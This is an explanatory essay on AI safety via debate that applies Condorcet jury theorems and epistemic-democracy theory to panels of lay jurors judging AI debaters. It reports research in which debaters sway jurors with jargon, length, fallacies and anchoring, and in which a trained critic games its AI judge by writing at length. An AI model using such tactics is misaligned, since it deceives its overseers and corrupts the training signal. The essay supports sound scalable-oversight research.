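# When Lay Jurors Judging AI Debates Are Wrong More Often Than Right

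## AI debates, lay juries and why one half matters

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge may be one person, another AI model, or a panel of lay jurors, who have no expertise in the question and vote on which debater is right.

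How far to trust such a panel depends first on the jurors' accuracy, the probability that a juror votes for the correct answer. Jury theorists call this competence. On a question with two possible answers, guessing by coin toss gives an accuracy of one half. When jurors vote independently, the majority of a large panel is more reliable than a single juror if their accuracy is above one half, and less reliable if it is below. In the second case, adding more jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

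### How a debate runs

Irving and colleagues describe a zero-sum game in which two debaters receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing.

In their example, one debater proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, then towards Alaska when the first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer, Bali wins, and the judge would have chosen badly by stopping at the passport objection.

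Nobody in this exchange listed every consideration, such as beaches or cost, and Irving and colleagues argue that nobody has to. A strong opponent attacks an answer where it is weakest, so an answer that survives would probably have survived other attacks too. They compare this with the board game Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate two professionals' moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is likely the better player.

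In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign one correct and one incorrect answer so they can count how often judges choose correctly. The debater with the correct answer is the true side, and its opponent is the false side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the same detective story and had each accuse a different suspect. Over six turns, each side described the scene, argued for its accusation and rebutted the other's. A juror who had not read the story then decided who the culprit was.

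Debate formats differ in ways that may affect jurors. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge could question the debaters and decided when to stop, losing a few points for every extra round. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed jurors a finished transcript in which each side had three turns of about 100 words. Both debaters wrote at the same time, because earlier work had suggested that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

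### What the opponent is for

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn higher ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Michael and colleagues point out that if they cannot, the training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of supervising a system on tasks that its supervisors cannot check unaided. One proposed solution is debate, in which a second, equally capable system looks for flaws in the first system's output, and the human only has to recognise the flaws it points out.

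To test whether having an opponent makes a difference, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it but hears no rebuttal. The consultant's answer is assigned at random, so it is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges would have as much text per round as in a debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, and a real assistant may well be right more than half the time. A debate that beats consultancy therefore shows that an opponent helps against this kind of adviser, but not that debate is better than asking a good model directly.

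A verdict can settle a single question or help train a model. In training, the developer rewards the winner so that later versions of the model argue more as the winner did. Training was the original purpose. Irving and colleagues expected that a model trained this way could eventually just state its answer without a debate. They also expected human time to run short, so they suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates in people's place. Any systematic mistake the jurors make would then carry over into debates that no juror reads.

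Panels fit into this scheme. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. They sampled the judge eight times per debate and rewarded each debater with its share of the votes, so a debater with six of the eight votes received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for longer than when a single model argued unopposed. But in preliminary runs without word limits, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length.

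Even occasional wrong verdicts can greatly increase a learner's mistakes in training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) constructed learning problems in which a learner with a perfect judge makes at most *d* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts raise that number to the order of *d* times *k*. Corrupted feedback does far less damage in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels. These problems are deliberate worst cases and do not predict what happens in a typical training run. Still, they are a reason to hold a panel whose votes train a model to a higher standard than one that settles a single dispute.

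### The premise that lies are harder to defend

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the point with a photograph that two debaters can see and the judge cannot. The honest debater says that a small rectangle in the picture contains a cat's green eye. The dishonest debater, who claims the picture shows a dog, answers that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument narrows until it depends on a single pixel, which the honest debater can show the judge. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult.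 They also said that one can believe debate works for cats and dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

Whether the claim holds in a given setting is, in their words, "empirical", and testing it largely means testing the judge. A refutation works only on someone who recognises it as one. People are subject to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think, so a false statement that a juror already believed may survive a sound rebuttal. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) picture debate as an amplifier that helps strong judges reach answers they could not have found alone but strengthens the biases of weak ones. Debate would then work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it. They offer the threshold as an intuition, without proving it or estimating where it lies.

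Liu and colleagues found direct evidence that jurors respond to more than the truth. They rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an anchoring first impression, and verdicts moved towards that side whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. They kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so their result describes a debater who has searched for a persuasive style, which is roughly what training to win would produce. The premise also requires debaters of similar strength, since a much stronger debater on the false side may tell lies that its opponent cannot expose.

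### Why anyone would use several jurors

A single juror may be tired, inattentive or attached to an odd theory. If such failings differ from juror to juror, a majority vote cancels many of them out. Irving and colleagues therefore list two possible remedies if single judges prove too weak, which are taking a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges and giving better judges more weight. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open problem whether pooling several raters' answers, perhaps weighted by confidence, or letting the raters talk first would give a better training signal. Pooling helps much less when most jurors share the same failing.

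Disputes about values give a different reason to use a jury. Irving and Askell expect people to go on disagreeing about which actions are good even with their biases corrected, all the world's knowledge at hand and unlimited time to think. A lone judge would then impose one person's values on everyone else. Drawing citizens by lot brings a population's range of views onto the panel and prevents the convener from picking jurors to suit a preferred outcome. This supports the panel's legitimacy but does not make the jurors more accurate. Most disputes about values also contain questions of fact, and even a perfectly representative panel can get those wrong.

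### Condorcet's result

The mathematical case for counting votes begins with the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who asked in 1785 how likely a majority is to be right. His answer was the first jury theorem. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, defines a jury theorem as a theorem about the probability that a majority choosing between two alternatives is correct. The main assumption is that one of the alternatives is correct. Condorcet also assumed that voters decide independently and are equally accurate.

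Under those conditions, the effect of adding jurors depends on whether their accuracy is above or below one half. Above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its reliability approaches certainty as it grows. Below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, so the best jury has one member. At exactly one half, the size of the group makes no difference.

If three jurors vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in another 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little better than one juror alone. If each is right 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 6.4% plus 28.8%, or 35.2%, a little worse than one juror alone. Adding jurors moves the majority's accuracy further from a single juror's in both cases.

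The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that Condorcet's conclusions remain controversial. Other theorists have derived rival conclusions, in which the best group is small or a huge group can still be wrong. The assumption that jurors judge independently is an obvious weak point for an AI debate, because every juror reads the same speeches and can fall for the same trick.

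### Guessing, being misled and being made worse

A juror who knows nothing about a question and guesses between two answers is right half the time. Jurors who are right less often than that have been drawn towards the wrong answer, either by a false belief they already held or by better arguments from the false side. People might say "the jurors had no idea" in either case, but adding misled jurors makes the verdict worse, while adding jurors who guess only wastes their time.

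The experiments by Carro and colleagues contain both conditions. The researchers asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Before reading a debate, 41% chose the correct statement, which is below chance, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to hold a false general belief about the topic. After the debate, 58% were right. People who questioned a consultant instead stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, both before and after.

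A debate can make jurors less accurate and still leave them well above one half. When Carro and colleagues used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, its accuracy fell from 85% before the debate to 79% after it, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A majority of three independent jurors would be right about 89% of the time at 79% accuracy, compared with about 94% without the debate. The convener should then keep the panel and drop the debate. A debate can also make jurors more accurate but leave them below one half. If it raises their accuracy from 30% to 45%, a majority vote will still be right less often than a single juror. Adding independent jurors therefore helps only if their accuracy after the debate is above one half, while the debate itself helps only if it raises their accuracy.

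Jurors can average near 50% accuracy without guessing. Carro and colleagues instructed the same AI model to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. Its accuracy before the debate averaged 52%, but it was 91% with the true belief and 13% with the false one. Similarly, jurors who average 50% over ten questions may be right 90% of the time on five of them and 10% of the time on the rest. A large panel of these jurors would almost always be right on the first five and almost always wrong on the others. A convener therefore needs to know the jurors' accuracy on the question being debated.

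### What a convener has to decide

The order matters, because a bad answer early on makes the later choices pointless.

1. Does the question have a correct answer, and by what standard could someone establish it?
2. How reliable must the verdict be, and what accuracy would each juror need for a majority to reach that level?
3. Have people like these jurors reached that accuracy on comparable questions, and did a debate help them?
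4. Are the debaters evenly matched, or could the false side be the more persuasive one?
5. Do most lay people start out believing the same wrong answer to this question?
6. How does this panel perform on similar debates whose correct answers the convener already knows?
7. How many jurors should vote, under what rule, and should they talk to one another first?

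## Deciding what counts as a correct verdict

Jurors can be right more often or less often than half the time only if one of the answers is correct regardless of what they decide. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, the facts that make an answer correct must not depend on who votes, how they discuss the matter or how their votes are counted. These may be logical facts, such as whether an argument is valid, or empirical facts, such as the average global temperature in 2100. They may also be normative facts about what is just or good, though philosophers dispute whether such facts exist.

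Dietrich and Spiekermann think the usual problem in politics is that the question is ambiguous. Voters choosing a president may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and the answers can differ. A debate about the "best" treatment for an illness is ambiguous in the same way until the convener says whether "best" means longest survival or fewest side effects.

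### Standards a convener can use

A fact that someone can look up or compute is the easiest standard to apply. In the detective-story debates described earlier, the researchers knew the culprit and could immediately mark every juror right or wrong. But a convener who can look up the answer does not need a panel, so checkable facts are mainly useful for scoring practice questions, which may be easier than the real one. The evidence may also not settle the fact. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a criminal trial in which all the available evidence is inconclusive. A juror who weighs that evidence perfectly may still convict an innocent person. The convener has to decide whether to score jurors against what happened or against what the evidence supported.

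The convener can check a forecast against the later outcome, but has to wait for it. Outcomes help less with strategy, because most strategic questions are about which of two actions would work better, and the convener can see the result of only the one taken. A firm that delays a product and prospers never learns how an early launch would have gone. A sound choice can also turn out badly through bad luck, so the convener needs many similar decisions to judge from.

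People often measure a substitute for the correct verdict. William Berger and Adam Sales, for example, used survey data to show that US voters since 1980 had usually picked the presidential candidate who was better for economic growth, and they took this as evidence that voters are competent. Williams (2025) replies in *Does this democracy work?* that other considerations sometimes outweigh growth, so a good judge of growth may be a poor judge of who should be president.

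Expert agreement is a quick standard to apply when experts exist and agree. The economist Bryan Caplan relied on it to argue that voters make systematic errors, such as underestimating the benefits of markets and foreign trade. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, objects that economists disagree about how to weigh the values at stake, so rejecting a policy that economists favour does not show that voters are ignorant. Expert agreement is a fair standard for judging whether a tariff will raise prices, but a poor one for judging whether to impose it. It also cannot settle questions that AI systems can answer better than any human expert, which are the questions debate was invented for.

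For questions of value, the convener can treat as correct the judgment people would reach after longer and better informed reflection. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that a society may have constructed the correct answer, provided it did so before the vote. A convener could estimate this judgment by giving a separate group several days, full documents and access to experts who disagree, and recording its conclusion before the panel meets. This is expensive, and longer discussion can spread misleading evidence as well as good evidence. The group should not hear the same AI debaters, because a trick that fools the panel may fool the group too. If several such groups reach different conclusions, the convener has no single answer to score the panel against.

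Without an outside standard, a convener cannot tell from the votes whether the jurors' average accuracy is above or below one half. Robert Goodin and the philosopher David Estlund (2004) point out that, under the assumptions of the jury theorem, a 60–40 split implies an average accuracy of either 0.60 or 0.40. Williams compares this problem to checking a thermometer. A chemist has to check it against water of known temperature, but needs an accurate thermometer to learn that temperature. Chemists solved this by correcting their instruments and their beliefs about temperature against each other over many rounds. Williams prefers a similar method for judging democracies, in which experts study both how people voted and how the decisions turned out, and use each set of findings to correct the other. A convener who does this gets judgments that are consistent with each other, which is a weaker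 result than measuring the jurors' accuracy.

### Whether a majority can be wrong about values

Epistemic democrats think it can. Schwartzberg quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen's 1986 statement of the view, which has three elements. There is a standard of correct decisions that does not depend on the outcome of votes. A vote expresses a belief about what meets that standard, rather than a personal preference. And people adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe. Goodin and Spiekermann argue in *An epistemic theory of democracy* that democracy tends to track the truth under certain idealised assumptions. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2020), they assume an objective standard throughout the book except in the chapters on pluralism and factionalism.

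Estlund (2009) uses a minimal notion of truth in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, and a majority that votes otherwise is mistaken. Estlund also asks why, if fairness were all that mattered, a society should not replace elections with a coin toss, which also gives everyone an equal chance. Most people would object, and Estlund's explanation is that they expect voters to make better decisions than a coin toss would.

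On this view, a mistaken decision can still bind people. Estlund compares it with a criminal trial, where a jailer may not free a convict even if the jailer believes the convict is innocent. The trial has this authority partly because it tends to reach correct verdicts. A panel might likewise have the authority to settle a dispute between two parties even when it decides wrongly. But when a wrong verdict is used to train a model, the model learns the mistake whether or not the panel had authority.

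Proceduralists reject the idea of a correct outcome that is independent of the vote. In the pure form of this view, which List and Goodin (2001) describe in *Epistemic Democracy*, an outcome is right because the right procedure produced it. Voters then can't do better or worse than chance, because there is no independent answer for their votes to match. Schwartzberg defends a more moderate position, giving up the independent standard but still expecting institutions to help citizens form careful judgments and to count those judgments equally. This position draws on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that as long as objective values are not evident beyond dispute, people have only their opinions about them.

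Waldron's point is about what people can know, and it leaves open whether a correct answer exists. A convener who accepts it should say that the jurors' accuracy on a value question is unknown, while a pure proceduralist would say that there is no accuracy to measure, so neither can report a number. Disagreement of this kind can also be a reason to hold a vote. In *The epistemic circumstances of democracy*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that there is a good case for deciding democratically when nobody has independent authority on the correct answer.

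### A verdict that ignores how many people are affected

Suppose a panel hears a debate about two health programmes that cost the same. The first would prevent 2,000 deaths a year and the second 200. The debater for the second programme tells the story of one sick child, and most jurors vote for that programme.

An epistemic democrat can say that the majority got this wrong, while a pure proceduralist can only object to the procedure, for instance if the jurors never saw the figures. Suppose the jurors did see them, and the convener now puts the two numbers side by side and asks again. If most jurors switch, saying they had not taken in the difference, the original verdict was a mistake by their own standards. A pure proceduralist would still have to treat both votes as equally right, even though the jurors disown the first. That is hard to accept, which is a good reason to think that majorities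 can be mistaken about at least some questions of value.

The jurors may instead keep their votes and explain that the smaller programme serves a region that earlier budgets neglected. They are now weighing the number of deaths, which they had ignored, against fairness. An epistemic democrat may still believe they are wrong, but needs a moral argument to show it, and other reasonable people may reject that argument. A convener can count overlooking the figures as an error, but should not score the considered judgment.

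Epistemic democrats can also disagree about the standard of correctness. Under one standard Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, the correct option is the one that is best for the most people. Another adds up how much each person gains or loses. A policy that helps 60 people slightly and harms 40 severely is correct by the first standard but may be incorrect by the second. The convener has to choose a standard before anyone can measure accuracy.

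### Splitting a policy dispute into facts and values

Many disputes become easier to score once the convener takes them apart. Imagine a city deciding whether to lower the speed limit on its main roads from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. The case for doing so might consist of two factual premises and a value judgment:

- The lower limit would prevent at least 20 serious injuries a year.
- It would add less than two minutes to the average trip.
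- Preventing 20 serious injuries a year is worth two minutes a trip.

Suppose both factual premises are true and every juror accepts the value judgment, but only 35% of jurors believe the premise about delay. Most expect trips to take ten minutes longer, so they vote against the lower limit and it fails. The panel is below chance on the delay, but its weighing is sound, since someone can reasonably accept a two-minute delay to prevent 20 injuries and refuse a ten-minute one. A convener who saw only the final vote might wrongly conclude that the jurors cared little about injuries. Asking them separately how long they expect the delay to be, and whether they would support the limit if the delay were under two minutes, would show that they opposed it because of the delay they expected.

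Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish two ways for a group to vote on such a question. In the conclusion-based procedure, members vote directly on the policy. In the premise-based procedure, they vote on each premise and the group adopts whatever follows. Suppose each juror has a 70% chance of being right about each factual premise, independently of the other. A juror then accepts both true premises, and so supports the lower limit, only 49% of the time. Each juror is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right about the policy. With eleven independent jurors, a majority approves the limit in a direct vote about 47% of the time, while majorities accept both premises in separate votes about 85% of the time.

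The premise-based procedure does not help when jurors are more often wrong than right about a premise, because the majority will probably get that premise wrong. Only 35% of jurors believe the truth about the delay, so the convener would do better to measure the delay on a trial stretch of road, tell the jurors the result and leave the weighing to them.

Whoever splits a dispute gains power, because they decide, for example, that injuries and delays matter and that noise or the cost of enforcement does not. Words such as "serious" also put a value judgment into a factual premise. Schwartzberg raises a similar difficulty about welfare policy, where a voter could be predicting which bill would most reduce poverty or which would most reduce fraud. Each prediction may have a correct answer, but the choice between them depends on what the policy is for. Similarly, in many disagreements about strategy,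 people can in principle be right or wrong about how to reach a goal once they agree on it, but until then they may be answering different questions.

### Why debate experiments mostly avoid value questions

To measure how often judges are right, an experimenter needs questions with known answers, which excludes most questions of value. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used subjective questions anyway in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, and accepted that they could not calculate accuracy. They began with 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They dropped every question on which any of their four AI models changed its answer when they reworded it, leaving 145. The four models debated these before a weaker AI judge, with no human jurors.

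The researchers measured how often each debater won and computed an Elo rating, a score also used in chess. Models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already held. This suggests that believing a position helps a model defend it, but the belief can be false, so a win is not evidence of a correct verdict. When another AI model compared individual arguments, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's own belief, especially for clarity and relevance. The researchers returned to factual statements for their later experiments with human judges.

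Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. Speaking order has no bearing on which of two answers is correct, so a juror whose verdict changes with the order must be wrong in one of the two versions. If 30% of verdicts change this way, average accuracy across both orders can be at most 85%, assuming the questions have correct answers. This check gives only an upper limit on accuracy, so it cannot show that jurors are right more than half the time.

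### More than two options

With three possible answers, a juror who guesses is right a third of the time, and with *k* answers the chance level is 1/*k*. Majority rule may also give no verdict. If the votes split 40–30–30, no answer has more than half. The usual alternative is plurality rule, under which the answer with the most votes wins.

List and Goodin extended the jury theorem to this rule. They assume that jurors vote independently and that each is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. The correct answer is then the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the panel grows. This holds even if each juror is right much less than half the time, because the wrong votes are split among several answers. Suppose each juror has a 30% chance of choosing the correct answer, a 20% chance of choosing each of three wrong answers, and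 a 10% chance of choosing a fourth wrong answer. List and Goodin calculate that the correct answer wins outright 65% of the time with 51 jurors and 98% of the time with 301.

Accuracy above 1/*k* is sufficient only if the errors spread evenly across the wrong answers. If 40% of jurors favour the correct answer, 45% favour one wrong answer and 15% favour another, the jurors are above the chance level of one third, but a large panel will almost always choose the popular wrong answer. With more than two options, the convener therefore has to compare the jurors' accuracy with the vote share of the most popular wrong answer.

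Other voting rules use more information, such as each juror's full ranking of the answers. In List and Goodin's calculations for 51 voters who split 40–30–30 on average, plurality rule picks the correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 76% for the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. The gap is smaller when jurors are more accurate, and List and Goodin conclude that all the standard rules do almost equally well in large groups.

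An AI debate usually has two sides, so the convener may have to cut a longer list of answers down to two. If neither is correct, the panel's verdict will be wrong. The convener could instead ask whether one particular answer is correct, but a very specific claim can be hard to recognise as true. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a climate panel asked whether temperatures will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, when the evidence fits many nearby figures equally well. The same thing can happen with the five answers above. Only 30% of jurors choose the correct one, so if the convener asks whether it is correct and everyone votes according to their first choice, 70% will say no. A large panel that would have found the right answer among the five will then almost certainly reject it.

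## Calculating what a majority does at a given accuracy

Under Condorcet's assumptions, two numbers determine how often a majority is right: the number of jurors, *n*, and the accuracy of each, *p*.

### The binomial formula

If three jurors are each right 29% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.29³, or 0.024. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.29² × 0.71, or 0.179, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 20% of the time, compared with 29% for a single juror.

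For any odd number of jurors, the same reasoning gives the binomial formula:

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up the terms from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Here *k* is the number of jurors who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors from a panel of *n*. With 11 jurors who are each right 29% of the time, exactly six are right 5.0% of the time, exactly seven 1.4% of the time, and eight or more 0.3% of the time, so the majority is right 6.7% of the time. If each juror's accuracy were 71%, the majority would be wrong 6.7% of the time and right 93.3% of the time.

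A convener often starts with the reliability the panel must reach and works out how accurate each juror has to be. For a majority to be right 90% of the time, each juror needs an accuracy of about 80% in a panel of three, 68% in a panel of 11 and 59% in a panel of 51. If the jurors' accuracy is below one half, no panel size reaches 90%. Adding one juror to an odd-numbered panel doesn't help either, so 12 jurors who settle ties by tossing a coin are right exactly as often as 11.

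### Why large panels approach certainty

By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near *p* as the panel grows. At an accuracy of 29%, a majority is correct only if that share is more than 21 percentage points above its expected value. The share's standard deviation, its typical distance from 29%, is about 14 points with 11 jurors and 4.5 points with 101. A correct majority is therefore unlikely with 11 jurors and practically impossible with 101.

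*Odds Law* (2026) uses *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result in probability, to show that when accuracy *p* is below one half, the majority of *n* jurors is right with probability at most exp(−2n(½ − p)²). For 101 jurors at 29% accuracy, this bound is about 1 in 7,400. The bound is loose for small panels. With 11 jurors it is 38%, while the true probability is 6.7%.

The formula squares the distance between juror accuracy and one half, so jurors who are only just below chance reduce a small panel's accuracy only slightly. Eleven jurors who are each right 49% of the time reach the right verdict 47% of the time. The formula's upper limit on the chance of a correct majority falls to 1% with 53 jurors at 29% accuracy, but only with about 23,000 at 49%.

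### What the margin of a vote says about the verdict

A convener who knows the jurors' accuracy, p, can learn more from the vote count. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that wins by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), regardless of the panel's size. If jurors are right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority is right 84% of the time.

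When jurors are right less than half the time, a wider margin makes the verdict less trustworthy. If each juror is right 29% of the time, a 6–5 majority is also right 29% of the time, but an 8–3 majority is right only 1.1% of the time. With 11 such jurors, the opposite of the majority verdict would be right 93% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann report a similar idea as an argument against systematic incompetence: people who discover they are usually wrong can reverse their judgments. But they can't discover this from the votes alone, which, as Goodin and Estlund's example of the 60–40 split showed, fit an accuracy above one half as well as one below it. If 11 jurors are each 71% accurate, a convener who reverses their majority verdict cuts the chance of a correct answer from 93% to 7%.

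### Jurors who differ in accuracy

Some jurors read more carefully or know more than others, so their accuracy differs. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) shows that in a large panel only the jurors' average accuracy matters. Condorcet's result for very large panels therefore holds for that average just as it does for equally accurate jurors. Each vote is a small part of the total and the jurors' independent errors largely cancel, so the share of correct votes settles near the average accuracy, however unequal the jurors are.

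This works only if the jurors' average accuracy stays clearly above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that if each new juror is less accurate than the last, and accuracy falls towards one half quickly enough, even a huge panel can be no better than a coin toss.

In a small panel, the majority can be right more than half the time even when the jurors' average accuracy is below 50%, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose two jurors are each right 74% of the time and the third is always wrong. Their average accuracy is 49%, but the majority is right when the first two both are, which happens 55% of the time. Now suppose two jurors are each right 26% of the time and the third is always right. Their average accuracy is 51%, but the majority is right only 45% of the time, because the first two are both wrong the other 55% of the time.

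Owen and colleagues calculated how far below one half the jurors' average accuracy can fall while the majority is still right more than half the time. When the average is close to one half, the most favorable arrangement gives a bare majority of the jurors equal accuracy and makes the rest always wrong, so that no correct votes are wasted on winning by more than necessary. Even then, the average must be above 48.6% for a panel of 11 and above 49.6% for a panel of 51. When the average is exactly one half, even a very large panel may be right anywhere from 39% to 61% of the time.

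When average accuracy is further from one half, differences in accuracy between jurors can still change how reliable a small panel is. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares three jurors who are each right 70% of the time with three whose accuracies are 100%, 100% and 10%. Both panels average 70%, but the equal jurors reach a correct majority 78% of the time, while the unequal ones always do.

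The examples above concern particular people, so they don't apply when a convener draws jurors at random from a large pool. If two-thirds of the pool are right 74% of the time and the rest are always wrong, each juror drawn has a 49.3% chance of being right, independently of the others. The ordinary binomial formula therefore applies, and the majority of a three-person panel is right 49% of the time. The 55% above required exactly two jurors who are right 74% of the time and one who is always wrong. For a random panel, the calculation needs only the pool's average accuracy on the question under debate.

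If the convener knows each juror's accuracy, counting the votes equally ignores that information. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) gives the best rule for independent jurors, which weights each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the juror's accuracy. The weight is zero at one half and negative below it, so the convener counts a below-chance juror's vote for the other side. In the panel with accuracies of 74%, 74% and zero, the convener can always get the right answer by reversing the vote of the juror who is always wrong and ignoring the other two.

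### Easy questions and misleading ones

Averaging accuracy across jurors on a single question does little harm, but averaging across questions can be badly misleading. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, 72%, 66%, 51% and 29% of jurors who explained their verdicts were right on the four stories. The average is 54.5%, but a panel judges one story at a time, so the convener should apply the binomial formula to each story and then average the results.

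The table gives the percentage of majorities that are correct when each story is equally likely to come up. The last column gives the mistaken forecast from putting the average accuracy straight into the formula.

| Jurors | Story at 72% | Story at 66% | Story at 51% | Story at 29% | Average over the stories | Forecast from 54.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
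| 3 | 80.9 | 73.2 | 51.5 | 20.4 | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| 11 | 94.2 | 86.8 | 52.7 | 6.7 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| 51 | >99.9 | 99.1 | 55.7 | 0.1 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| 1,001 | >99.9 | >99.9 | 73.7 | <0.1 | 68.4 | 99.8 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 100 |

With 11 jurors the two calculations give nearly the same result, 60% and 62%, so a convener who used only small panels might not notice the mistake. The gap widens as the panel grows. A panel of unlimited size is right on three quarters of the stories and always wrong on the rest.

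The 75% limit also depends heavily on the third story, where jurors are 51% accurate. At that accuracy, a jury needs nearly 7,000 members for its majority to be right 95% of the time. If the true accuracy were 49%, a difference far too small for a modest experiment to detect, the limit would drop to 50%.

A lopsided vote is weaker evidence here than it would be if the jurors' accuracy were known. If 11 jurors judge one of these stories and the convener does not know which, a 6–5 majority is right 54% of the time, an 8–3 majority 63%, and a unanimous verdict 62%. Unanimous verdicts nearly always come from one of the two easiest stories or from the misleading one, and the convener cannot tell which from the vote.

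In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) revised the jury theorem to address this difficulty. They argue that Condorcet's two premises, that jurors are independent and that they are competent, are hard to justify together. Votes have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared assumptions or even a hot room, so jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake. Making their votes independent requires holding all these causes fixed and considering the jurors' accuracy on one specific problem. But some problems are misleading, and jurors are not competent on those.

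In an AI debate, the specific problem includes the question, the transcript and anything else that affects the whole panel. Once all of this is fixed, it is reasonable to treat jurors' votes as independent if they vote privately, but not to assume that their accuracy is above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore drop that assumption and require only that an accuracy any given distance above one half be at least as likely as one the same distance below. For example, an accuracy of 60% must be at least as likely as 40%, and 80% at least as likely as 20%.

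Under this weaker premise, larger panels are still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but they do not become infallible. Their reliability approaches the share of problems on which jurors' accuracy is above 50%, plus half the share on which it is exactly 50%. The four detective stories narrowly fail to meet this premise, because an accuracy of 29% would need a counterpart at 71% and the nearest is 72%. The direct calculation in the table still shows larger panels doing better.

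When the premise fails more seriously, adding jurors can make the majority less accurate even though the jurors' average accuracy is high. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine economists who are right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on difficult ones, with the two kinds equally common. A single economist is right 74% of the time, and a majority of a panel of 11 does about as well. With 1,001 economists, the majority is right 63% of the time. With 10,001, it is right 51% of the time, because the majority of a panel that large is almost always wrong on the difficult problems.

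A preference for one kind of answer has a similar effect. Suppose jurors tend to believe the debater who says a product is dangerous, so they are right 80% of the time when it is dangerous and 40% when it is safe. If half the products are dangerous, the jurors' average accuracy is 60%, but the majority of a very large panel would judge every product dangerous and be right only half the time.

### When every juror reads the same transcript

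Adding jurors to a panel does not add evidence to the debate. Dietrich and List (2004) built this into a jury theorem in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's model treats each vote as a separate signal about the truth, whereas in theirs the truth influences the votes only through the shared evidence. Once that evidence is fixed, the votes are independent of one another.

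The model compares jurors with an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but does not know the truth. Evidence is misleading when even this observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Dietrich and List's example is an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the crime scene. They assume that each juror agrees with the ideal observer more than half the time. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer, so the majority's chance of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

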